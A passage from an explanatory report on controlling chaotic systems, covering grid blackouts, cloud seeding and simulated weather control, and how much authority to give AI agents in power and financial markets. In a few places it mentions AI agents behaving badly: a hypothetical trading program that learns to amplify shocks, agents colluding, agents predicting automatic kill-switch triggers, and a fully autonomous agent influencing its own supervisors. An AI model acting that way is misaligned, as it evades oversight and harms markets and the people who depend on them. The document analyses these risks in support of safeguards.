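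Authorities can also change how the participants respond. Germany ordered the owners of hundreds of thousands of solar installations to accept new settings, but no regulator could order traders to stop anticipating each other. *Protective relays*, which disconnect equipment when its current, voltage or frequency goes out of range, limit the physical damage a bad decision can do. Partly because of them, operators could restart the Spanish transmission grid by about 4 a.m. the next day. The blackout may still have led to several deaths.

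The Iberian blackout shows how much these advantages depend on upkeep. Spain had rules on voltage control and protection settings, but some generators did not follow them, and the grid operator could not see most of the small solar installations. Relays disconnected equipment to protect it, which spread the failure. EPRI notes that some grid operators' simulators treat small solar installations simply as a reduction in demand, with no protective switches. A controller trained in such a simulator could learn that a voltage just below the limit is harmless, because none of the simulated panels would disconnect.

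## Weather forecasting and attempts to change the weather

Unlike the power grid, the atmosphere was not designed by people, and nobody can restart it after a mistake. But the atmosphere does not react to forecasts, so attempts to change the weather are a good test of how much chaos alone limits an intervention.

### Credit and blame for hurricanes

On 13 October 1947, an aircraft from Project Cirrus, a study of *cloud seeding* by General Electric and the US armed forces, dropped crushed dry ice into a hurricane that was moving away from the south-eastern United States. Seeding adds dry ice or silver iodide to clouds to freeze some of their supercooled water, which is water that is still liquid below its normal freezing point. The hurricane then turned west and struck the coast near Savannah, Georgia, two days after the flight.

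Irving Langmuir, the Nobel-winning chemist behind the project, believed the seeding had turned the storm. Many people in Georgia agreed, and some threatened to sue. But later evidence suggested that the hurricane had begun to turn before the aircraft reached it. A storm in 1906 had also followed a similar path without seeding.

Researchers on Project Stormfury, which the US government ran from 1962 to 1983, had to determine whether their cloud seeding had weakened hurricanes. Crews seeded clouds just outside the *eyewall*, the ring of tall clouds and strongest winds around a hurricane's centre. They hoped that the freezing water would release heat and build a wider ring, in which the air would turn more slowly, as a spinning skater slows by stretching out their arms. Counting a trial in 1961, crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and the winds fell by 10% to 30% on four of those days.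 In Hurricane Debbie in 1969, they fell by about 30% after one day's seeding and about 15% after another.

By the 1980s, researchers with better instruments had seen that unseeded hurricanes, too, often form a second eyewall outside the first, which cuts off the inner eyewall's supply of moist air and weakens the storm for a while. Hurricanes also turned out to contain too little supercooled water for seeding to have much effect.

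People even blamed Stormfury for a hurricane it had not seeded. In 1965 its managers called off a plan to seed Hurricane Betsy after the storm turned towards land, but newspapers had already reported that the seeding would go ahead. Betsy struck Florida and Louisiana, and officials then had to persuade Congress that they had not seeded it.

Nobody could settle these arguments by studying a single storm, because there was no identical unseeded storm to compare it with. Comparing many storms would have required far more of them than Stormfury had. Suppose that a hurricane's strongest winds typically change by 15% in a day for natural reasons, and that seeding lowers them by 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 35 seeded storms and 35 unseeded ones, with seeding assigned at random. Crews were also allowed to seed only hurricanes that were very unlikely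 to approach land within a day, a sensible rule that left few candidates.

### What cloud seeding can do

Ordinary clouds are more common than hurricanes, so researchers have been able to run randomised trials on them. In Wyoming, researchers chose at random which of two mountain ranges to seed in each suitable storm over six winters. They estimated that seeding added about 3% to the snowfall. In an Israeli trial that began in 2013, the estimated increase in rain after seven years was about 2%. Chance could easily have produced either increase, but neither result rules out a modest benefit.

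The clearest physical evidence that cloud seeding can produce snow comes from SNOWIE, a 2017 field experiment in Idaho. *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) credits it with the first unambiguous evidence of every step from the release of silver iodide to snow on the ground. On radar, the new snow appeared in zigzag lines that matched the aircraft's path. Natural snow does not fall in zigzags, so the researchers could attribute these lines to seeding without a separate control group. Three seeding flights produced about 700,000 cubic metres of water, enough to fill some 280 Olympic swimming pools. However, the researchers chose clouds that were producing little snow naturally, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much seeding adds over a whole winter.

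Cloud seeding can get a little more snow out of a cloud that already contains supercooled liquid water. Steering a storm requires a small change to grow into a large one in a predictable direction.

### Practising on a simulated atmosphere

A simulation supplies the missing second copy, but it can make control look too easy if the controller knows the simulated weather exactly. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz’s butterfly attractor*, proposed a fairer test:

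1. Run one simulation as "nature" and hide it from the controller.
2. Give the controller measurements of nature with random errors added.
3. Let it combine these with its earlier forecasts to make several slightly different estimates of the present state, called an *ensemble*.
4. Run a forecast from each estimate.
5. If any forecast reaches the unwanted outcome, compare it with one that does not, and use the difference to choose the direction of a small push.
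6. Apply such pushes to nature until the next measurement, then repeat.

One experiment tested control on the Lorenz-63 model, three equations whose solution traces a shape like a butterfly's wings and switches between the wings at irregular times. The controller had to keep the simulation that stood in for nature in one wing for 8,000 steps, or about 107 loops. It used an ensemble of only three forecasts, each covering about four loops.

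| Size of each push | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.3 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 21 |

The measurement errors had a typical size of 1.4, and the controller's estimate of nature's position was typically off by 0.32, more than six times the size of a 0.05 push. The controller could still succeed because it kept measuring and correcting, as in the OGY method.

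Larger pushes did worse because some of them were unnecessary. Small pushes made after false alarms were harmless, and small pushes that failed to prevent a switch at first still helped because their effects added up. Above 0.2, both kinds of push did harm. Control also rarely worked when the forecasts covered less than 2.5 loops, about as long as a switch takes to develop.

Later studies used models that more closely resemble weather. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small pushes to avoid extreme values among 40 variables arranged in a circle, like weather stations along a line of latitude. Sawada (2024), in *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method*, used the same model and let the controller measure only half of the variables. The controller acted only when it forecast a one-in-a-thousand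 extreme about a day ahead, and it discarded the smallest pushes because no real machine could deliver them.

In all of these tests, the simulated atmosphere and the forecasts follow essentially the same equations. A real controller's model would also have errors in how it represents the atmosphere.

### A simulated tropical cyclone

Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, moved the test to a realistic weather model. Their controller ran 100 one-hour forecasts of a simulated cyclone and could remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. They aimed to raise the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals, which would weaken the winds.

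The best places to remove vapour were about 250 km from the cyclone's centre, near the most active thunderstorms. Drier air there weakened the eyewall clouds and reduced the heat they released. The cyclone weakened under all but one of the six settings tried, the exception being the one that allowed the fewest interventions. The controller could work on less than 1,000 square kilometres at any one time. Proposals to weaken cyclones by cooling the sea involve about 100 times that area.

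The controller removed about half a gram of water vapour from each kilogram of air in a layer 500 metres deep. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that comes to almost 300,000 tonnes of water, and an hour later the controller may need to act somewhere else. Sawada and colleagues suggest spreading a thin chemical film on the sea, which can cut evaporation by up to half in ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well it would work in hurricane waves.

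The controller also had much better data than a real one would, with hourly readings of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km. The study covers one idealised storm, and the researchers leave the success rate to future work. Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control*, cut the rain from a simulated cloud by 10%, after running their small two-dimensional model 3,880 times to find the right changes. They wrote that no study had succeeded in controlling severe weather in the real world.

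### Weather Jiu-Jitsu

AI weather models can run thousands of such trials quickly, so *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses them to design changes in rainfall. The paper also mentions a Japanese government programme that aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050.

Huang and colleagues have a larger ambition, which is to steer hurricanes and cold spells by disturbing the air upstream several days ahead. They look for places where nearby air currents separate fastest, nudge the air at two or three of them, and let the atmosphere amplify the change. They tested the idea on three past events in Aurora, an AI weather model:

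| Event | Simulated effect of the nudges |
|---|---|
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | Track moved by about 322 km |
| Texas freeze, 2021 | Lowest temperatures about 10°C less extreme |
| Atmospheric river (a long band of moist air), 2022 | About 5% less moisture carried |

ASU News' *'Weather jiujitsu' could help us combat extreme weather* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of making the Texas freeze 50 degrees Fahrenheit warmer. That figure may come from converting 10°C as a thermometer reading instead of as a temperature difference, which would be 18 degrees Fahrenheit.

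The essay's claim that control inputs stay below 2% of the system's energy comes from models with three variables. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2025) describes one of these models as an idealised picture of the jet stream and the eddies around it. The nudges in Aurora warmed the air by 6.7 to 10.4°C and changed its moisture by 2.3 to 3.4 grams per kilogram, which are not small changes in the ordinary sense.

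It is hard to see which device could produce these nudges, which imitate cloud seeding but warm the air by 6.7 degrees. Freezing a gram of water in each kilogram of air warms the air by only about a third of a degree, so freezing alone would take about 20 grams per kilogram. Clouds rarely hold more than a few grams of supercooled water per kilogram of air. Vapour that settles on the new ice would release more heat, though probably not nearly enough.

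Huang and colleagues also mention using lasers to direct lightning to a point inside a cloud. If the nudge had to warm a layer of air 100 km square and 1 km deep by 8°C, it would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ joules, roughly what all the world's power stations produce in five hours. A lightning flash releases around a billion joules, so the lasers would have to direct some 60 million flashes. A smaller patch would need proportionally less energy.

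Many small nudges, adjusted as the storm develops, might replace one large one. Control worked this way in the Lorenz models, but it requires a model that responds correctly to small nudges.

### Why control of one region wears off

Nobody can push the whole atmosphere at once, so any real controller would act on one region while weather kept flowing in from outside. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, estimates how long such control can last:

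control time ≈ (1/λ) × ln[(γ + λ) × inside gap ÷ (b × outside gap)].

The gap is the difference between the actual weather and the target weather. Outside the controlled region, it grows at rate λ. Inside, the controller shrinks it at rate γ, and b measures how strongly the weather outside affects the weather inside. Control lasts until the gap inside returns to its starting size.

If λ = 0.4 per day, γ = 4, b = 2 and the inside and outside gaps are equal, control lasts about two days. Doubling the controller's strength extends this to only 3.6 days, because the outside gap grows exponentially. Choosing a modest goal is more effective. If the desired weather differs from the natural weather mainly inside the region, so that the inside gap is five times the outside one, the original controller keeps control for six days.

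Sawada tested the idea on 100 pairs of simulations of a simpler chaotic system. The controller could bring the whole system to the desired state with enough actuators everywhere, but when the same actuators were only in a small region, it succeeded briefly and then lost control. The length of that success varied widely between pairs. By this reasoning, an isolated thunderstorm should be easier to control than a hurricane, which large-scale winds carry along.

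### Good forecasts and unreliable responses

Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI weather models now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures of forecast accuracy and need far less computing power.

These measures compare a forecast with the weather that followed. A controller relies on the difference between two forecasts, one with an intervention and one without, and only one of them can be checked against real weather. A model can therefore have an excellent forecasting record and still be wrong about what an intervention would do.

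AI weather models are least reliable at predicting the effects of the smallest interventions because they don't reproduce the butterfly effect. In physics-based models, tiny disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The August 2026 study by Hassanzadeh and colleagues lists Aurora among the AI models that lack this effect.

Suppose a controller's model shows a tiny push to a storm growing by a factor of e^(0.4t) in t days, or about 7 in five days. If the real push grows a hundredfold in the first day and only then slows to that rate, it grows almost 500-fold in five days, and its effect is 67 times as large as the controller planned. Unmeasured gusts grow just as fast and soon affect the storm as much as the push does, so the storm changes a lot, in a direction the controller cannot predict.

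Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should. But the study concludes that such models struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. The evidence for this is limited. At a scale of about 400 km, three of the models started with errors that were already as large as they could get, so the test could not show whether those models reproduce the growth. Only NeuralGCM started with much smaller errors, and they did not grow as fast as they should have. All the forecasts also began on the same day in June 2021.

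AI models do better with larger disturbances. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that such disturbances grow at similar rates in AI and physics-based models. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) used the AI model FuXi to search for the changes in starting conditions that would most alter a typhoon's path over five days. The most effective changes turned a typhoon from north to west and moved it by more than 1,400 km, both in FuXi and in the physics-based model WRF.

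This is good evidence that AI models can find where a storm is sensitive, and checking their suggestions in a physics-based model is a sensible safeguard. However, AI models are more reliable at predicting the effects of large changes to the atmosphere, which nobody can make, than the effects of small changes that might be feasible.

### Forecasts beyond 30 days

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the usual view that detailed forecasts cannot work much beyond two weeks. They adjusted the starting conditions of the AI model GraphCast, within the normal range of measurement error, until its forecast matched the weather that had followed. The adjustments improved all 732 forecasts and cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set with longer adjustments, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some skill remained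 at 33 days.

The method requires knowing the outcome in advance, so it cannot yet improve a real forecast. Part of the gain also comes from compensating for GraphCast's faults. The same starting conditions reduced the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast but by 21% in a different model. The experiment shows that GraphCast can reproduce a month of real weather from a plausible starting point, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could find that starting point in time for a forecast.

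Vonich and Hakim suggest that small errors may have little influence on large weather systems. If so, the lack of small-error growth in AI models is not necessarily a defect. This would help forecasters more than people trying to control the weather. A model's predicted response to a large intervention would be more trustworthy, but the effects of a very small intervention would mostly die out before they could move a hurricane.

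### Where the diverted storm goes

A storm diverted from one place may hit another. *Turning chaotic sensitivity from a bug into a feature* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, describes a hypothetical storm that threatens a major city but would destroy a resort used by rich and powerful people if diverted.

A New York court heard a milder version of this dispute in 1950, when the owners of a Catskills resort tried to stop New York City from seeding clouds to fill its reservoirs. The judge refused to stop the seeding, finding the harm to the resort speculative and the city's need for water greater. Later that decade, Texas ranchers said that seeding meant to prevent hail was destroying their rain clouds, and they won a court order against it. Neither court had good evidence of what the seeding had done.

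Huang and colleagues propose comparing large sets of simulations with and without the nudge. Suppose a storm hits a certain town in 10 of 100 simulations without the nudge and in 40 of 100 with it. If the nudge is carried out and the storm hits the town, a court might estimate a 75% chance that the nudge was responsible, because it accounts for 30 of the 40 cases. The accuracy of that figure depends on how well the model simulates the nudge's effect, and the defendant may own the model. People who were spared by the nudge also could not prove it, much as patients cannot tell whether a treatment prevented their illness.

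International law only partly covers attempts to change the weather. After the United States seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to wash out its enemy's supply routes, governments agreed the Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977. It bans military or other hostile uses of techniques that change the environment if the effects on another member state are widespread, long-lasting or severe. An understanding attached to the treaty lists cyclones among the things these techniques might alter. But the treaty expressly allows peaceful uses, so a country that steered a hurricane away from its own capital and into a neighbour's would probably not be breaking it unless someone could show hostile intent. The treaty also sets no compensation.

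When Stormfury's managers wanted to move their experiments to the western Pacific in the 1970s, China objected that a seeded typhoon might change course and strike its coast. Japan also objected, because typhoons bring much of its rain and weakening them could reduce it. If several countries could steer storms, each would have reason to counteract the others' interventions, and the weather would become partly reflexive.

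## How much control to give an AI agent, and with what limits

A company that manages thousands of home batteries can use an AI agent only to forecast electricity prices, or it can let the agent decide when every battery charges. There are several levels of control between these two. Giving the agent more control usually adds feedback and leaves people less time to correct a mistake.

### Five degrees of authority

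In the table, a *set-point* is the target that a controller tries to hold, such as a room temperature.

| What the agent may do | Example | Feedback that remains | Time for a person to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | Publish tomorrow's prices | People respond to the forecast | Hours, though nobody can take back a forecast that others have read |
| Advise | Recommend when to charge | As above, plus the effects of advice that staff follow | As long as the decision can wait |
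| Act within fixed limits | Charge at up to 20 MW | The agent's actions change its next measurements | Usually minutes or seconds, depending on the limits |
| Choose its own set-points | Decide how much energy to keep in reserve | Results also change what the agent aims for | Perhaps days, but each action may look normal |
| Act freely | Trade, sign contracts and change its own software | The agent can also affect whoever supervises it | Possibly none |

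For an agent with fixed limits, the time available is roughly

distance to the danger point ÷ fastest change the agent can cause.

If the local substation has 20 MW to spare and the batteries can add 5 MW a minute, people have four minutes before that capacity runs out. If the alarm takes one minute to sound and staff need two minutes to understand it, they have one minute left to act.

Letting an agent adjust set-points carries a different risk, because small changes can add up. If the agent lowers its power reserve slightly after every week without a shortage, the reserve may be almost empty after a calm year, even though no single reduction would have set off an alarm.

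Financial firms already give agents several of these degrees of authority. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, so they don't show how much money the agents control.

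If staff approve every recommendation an advisory agent makes, the feedback loop is the same as if the agent acted alone. Suppose one person reviews 200 recommendations an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each. If 1% are harmful and the reviewer catches half of those, one harmful action still goes ahead every hour on average. A high approval rate doesn't prove that the reviewer is inattentive, since a good agent's recommendations are usually right. The company could test the reviewer's attention by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows is wrong.

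### Caps on size and speed

The simplest limit is a cap on how large an action may be or how quickly it may change. A cap requires little knowledge of the agent, but it assumes that small actions have small effects.

The US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, after a faulty software update sent millions of unintended orders to the market. Knight had a limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Staff had time to react, but they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly, which activated the fault on those servers too.

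A cap can also prevent a controller from correcting a problem. Take the unstable system from the discussion of adaptive control, where

next deviation = 1.2 × deviation + action.

If the action can be at most 1 in either direction, the controller can recover only from deviations below 5. A deviation of 6 would grow to 7.2 without action, and the strongest permitted correction would reduce it only to 6.2. Limits on how fast a controller can act can also be dangerous. In 1993 a Swedish Gripen fighter crashed during a display over Stockholm, partly because its control surfaces could not move as fast as the pilot's commands required.

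An agent limited to small trades can still have large effects on a reflexive system, because the limit does not restrict how others respond to those trades.

### Safety filters

A *safety filter* checks each action before it takes effect and alters it if it would take the system too close to a limit. One common kind relies on a *control barrier function*, a formula for how much margin the system has left. The function is positive inside the permitted range and zero at its edge. The filter requires that

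next margin ≥ (1 − α) × present margin,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. In words, the system may use up at most a fixed share of its remaining margin in each step, so it has to approach the limit more and more slowly. The filter works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The filter uses a model of the system to predict the next margin.
3. If the prediction satisfies the inequality, the action goes ahead unchanged.
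4. If not, the filter substitutes the closest action that does.

Suppose the substation can carry 100 MW and its load is 80 MW, so the margin is 20 MW. With α at 0.3, the load may rise by 6 MW in the first minute, 4.2 MW in the second and 2.9 MW in the third. If the agent tries to add 10 MW in the first minute, the limit allows only 6. The load approaches 100 MW but never exceeds it.

This works only if the model is accurate. If household demand rises each minute by 2 MW more than the model predicts, and the agent always charges as fast as the filter allows, the load settles almost 7 MW above the limit. Engineers can prevent this by making the filter keep an extra 2 MW free at each step, provided they know the error will never exceed 2 MW.

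The filter also works only if a safe action is available. If household demand jumps by 35 MW and the batteries can supply only 10 MW, the load will exceed the limit whatever the filter does.

Reflexivity makes the error depend on the agent. Suppose three other companies have batteries on the same substation, and a low price leads all four agents to start charging at once. Each filter measures a margin of 20 MW and allows its agent to add 6 MW. Together they add 24 MW, which puts the load 4 MW over the limit even though every filter followed its rule. The companies could avoid this by dividing α by four, but someone would have to track how many companies have batteries on the substation.

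### Fallback controllers

A fallback controller has to take over while it can still rescue the system, which may be well before anything looks wrong. In the unstable system above, suppose the fallback can correct the deviation by 1 at each step and a faulty main controller can push it by 1 in the wrong direction. The fallback can then recover only from deviations below 5. The software that monitors the main controller has to switch to the fallback at about 3.3, because one more bad step would take the deviation to 1.2 × 3.3 + 1, or about 5. If switching takes one step longer, the threshold falls to about 1.9.

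A market may behave differently after the agent switches to its fallback, which these thresholds don't account for. If the fallback is to stop trading, other traders have one fewer buyer, and if many agents have similar triggers, they may all stop at once. If the fallback is to sell the agent's holdings, traders who know the trigger can push the price towards it and then buy cheaply when the agent is forced to sell.

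A power grid's fallback has to keep supplying customers, because turning everything off is the accident operators want to prevent. The fallback therefore needs working equipment and people who know how to use it.

### Different models

If agents fail for different reasons, the others can make up for one that fails. Suppose ten agents each fail in 1% of situations. If their failures were independent, all ten would practically never fail together. But if a tenth of each agent's failures came from one shared cause, such as a false news report they all believed, all ten would fail together in 0.1% of situations.

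Systems developed separately may not fail independently. In 1986, the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and John Knight reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than if their failures had been independent. AI models may have more in common than those programs did, since companies train them on much of the same text.

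Variety in the rules that trigger an action may matter more than variety in the models. In Kohli's simulation of household savings agents, giving the agents different risk settings reduced severe falls much more than adding AI providers did.

### When people race to beat a safeguard

A safeguard can change behaviour before it is triggered. At the start of January 2016, China introduced a *circuit breaker*, a rule that stops trading after a large price move. Trading paused for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved by 5%, and the market closed for the day if the move reached 7%.

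On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell by 5%, which paused trading. After the pause, the fall reached 7% in about six minutes. On 7 January the index hit the 5% threshold within 13 minutes of the opening, and the market closed about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

The thresholds were close together, which probably encouraged a rush to sell. After the first pause, anyone who needed to sell that day had to do so before prices fell another two percentage points. Traders who fear the next halt sell sooner, which makes it more likely. The US circuit breaker pauses trading at falls of 7% and 13% and closes the market only at 20%. If prices move at random, with a typical daily change of 5%, and half the day is left, the chance of falling another two points before the close is about 57%. The chance of falling another six,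 the distance between the first two US thresholds, is about 9%.

The Chinese market had other reasons to fall, since the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Share prices kept falling after the suspension, and the index lost about a fifth of its value over the month. The speed of the falls after each pause is therefore better evidence of a rush to sell than their size.

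In March 2020, US share prices fell far enough to trigger the first trading pause on four days, but never reached the threshold for the second. A working group from the exchanges and the trading industry concluded that the pauses had worked as intended and calmed the market. Nobody knows what would have happened without them, and the Federal Reserve was also intervening heavily that month. In the 2010 flash crash, prices began to recover after a pause of only five seconds.

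Halts for individual securities have a more mixed record. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times, often in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders found it hard to value a fund when some of the shares it held were not trading, so they were less willing to correct the fund's price.

A trading halt is more likely to help if it comes well before the next threshold, if traders expect the market to reopen soon, and if it covers everything they need to work out a fair price.

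### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has discussed these limits in unusual detail. Jonathan Hall is an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?* (May 2024), he imagined two trading programs built on neural networks. "Val" buys what is cheap and sells what is expensive, while "Flo" predicts what other traders will do and profits from it.

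Hall feared that programs like Val would make markets more efficient but more brittle. Investors would move their money to the best performers, leaving little reason to fund alternatives, and a surprise could hurt them all at once. Flo might learn that it makes the most money in unstable markets and so find ways to amplify a shock.

In the speech, Hall called for testing such programs against each other in simulated markets, training them to respect the regulator's rule book, and giving each one stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch. But he also warned that similar stop-loss rules can make many firms sell at the same time. A limit that protects one firm may therefore add to the danger for the market, as portfolio insurance did in 1987.

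Hall described this as a thought experiment about future programs. At the time, trading firms were cautious, and some used neural networks only to find trading signals, which they then built into simpler, more predictable programs. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets. The committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank disagreed and pointed to its simulations.

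By June 2026 the Bank was considering safeguards for whole markets. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also doubted that a "human in the loop" could realistically approve everything agents do, and said that rules on governance and accountability may have to become more sophisticated. This is compatible with Hall's view that the manager stays responsible for a trading program, because people can be accountable for a system without approving each of its actions.

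Breeden said in a speech that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concentrated on cyber-attacks and operational failures when it discussed the most advanced AI. The November edition (2026) adds that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions, and warns that shared technologies and providers are connecting financial firms more deeply. According to Business Quarter, the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

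In September, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

A kill switch could turn off one faulty agent, every AI agent, or all trading. Knight Capital needed something like the first. Turning off every AI agent while other trading continues would remove many buyers when prices are already falling. Stopping all trading avoids that problem, but traders who expect the stop may rush to sell first, as they probably did in China. The steepest part of the 2010 flash crash lasted only minutes, so the switch would probably need an automatic trigger, which agents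 could learn to predict.

### Legal rules

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. People must be able to oversee such a system, avoid relying on it too much, and stop it in a safe state. If the system keeps learning after its release, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. The Act also mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust.

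The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027. The duties may not cover some important uses. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, so a program that schedules power stations might not count. Trading programs are not on the high-risk list, but older EU rules require firms that use them to test them, set trading limits and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

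The United States has no general federal law on AI in critical infrastructure, and its 2024 federal guidance on the subject is voluntary. The country relies mostly on rules for each industry. Mandatory reliability standards for the power grid apply whatever technology an operator uses. They require certified people in the control rooms of the high-voltage network but do not specify how much the software may decide. Brokers must run automatic risk checks before their customers' orders reach an exchange, a rule regulators first enforced against Knight Capital. A 2025 Montana law requires a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure.

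These rules mostly apply to one system or one firm at a time, so all four battery companies in the earlier example could comply with their own limits and still overload a substation together.

### How control by AI could end in catastrophe

The argument that AI control could lead to a catastrophe has four premises:

1. Many organisations will give control authority to agents that make similar mistakes.
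2. The systems they control will be *tightly coupled*, which means that a failure in one part quickly spreads to others.
3. People will lose the skills to run these systems themselves.
4. No working fallback will be ready to take over.

If all four are true, a single unusual event could make many agents fail together in systems that nobody can stop or repair quickly. A market could close for weeks, or a power cut could last long enough for water and fuel to run out.

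Ross and colleagues found that different language models tend to make the same trades, which gives some support to the premise that AI agents make similar mistakes. The premise is weaker for power grids, where operators use many kinds of equipment.

Tight coupling already exists without AI. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The Iberian grid collapsed in well under a minute once large plants began to disconnect. AI agents that moved savings automatically could make a bank run even faster.

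Evidence that people lose skill when they rely on automation comes mostly from aviation and medicine. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The pilots did not recover control, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. At four centres in Poland, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. Other changes over that period may have contributed to the drop.

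The premise that there is no fallback is the least certain, because organisations can decide to keep one. But a fallback costs money every year and may seem useless while the agent works well, and the staff who understand it eventually retire.

The combined probability depends heavily on whether the premises tend to be true together. If the four were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But pressure to cut costs could lead firms to buy the same model, dismiss experienced staff and neglect the fallback. If the first premise had a 50% chance and each of the others had an 80% chance given those before it, the chance of all four would be about 26%. These numbers are only illustrations, and a catastrophe would still need an event to set it off.

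### Replies to the argument

Only 2% of the firms in the British survey had given agents broad autonomy, though the 22% that had given them conditional autonomy may be a better guide to where finance is going. Grid operators mostly use AI for advice. This slow adoption gives regulators time to learn from small failures, but agents with limited authority can still cause trouble if there are enough of them.

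Another reply is that protections already exist. Relays disconnect overloaded equipment, exchanges halt trading, and governments insure bank deposits. Deposit insurance suits a reflexive system especially well because it changes how people respond: a customer whose money is insured has little reason to act on a forecast of a bank run, whether it comes from a newspaper or an AI agent. But more than 90% of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the insured limit, and relays helped the Iberian blackout spread. Existing protections are a good reason to doubt that most failures would become catastrophes, but engineers and regulators didn't design them for large numbers of agents that respond in the same way.

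The third reply is that refusing to use a good controller also causes harm. Suppose an agent would reduce ordinary power cuts from ten hours per customer a year to four, but would add a small yearly chance of a month-long blackout. A month has about 720 hours, so the agent reduces the expected hours without power if that chance is below 6/720, or about 0.8% a year. If an hour in a month-long blackout does ten times as much harm as an hour in a short one, the threshold falls to about 0.08%. Showing by testing alone that the chance is that low would take about 3,600 years of operation without such a blackout.

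This reply is strongest where people are too slow to act, as in the last seconds before the Iberian blackout, although simpler automatic devices may be enough there. It is weaker for decisions that can wait an hour, because people can use the agent's forecasts without giving it authority to act.

Operators can also gain most of the benefit while keeping a working fallback. If the operator in the example ran the grid without the agent one day in every 30, the average customer would lose about 12 minutes of the six hours saved each year. The staff would stay in practice and regularly test whether they could still run the grid themselves.
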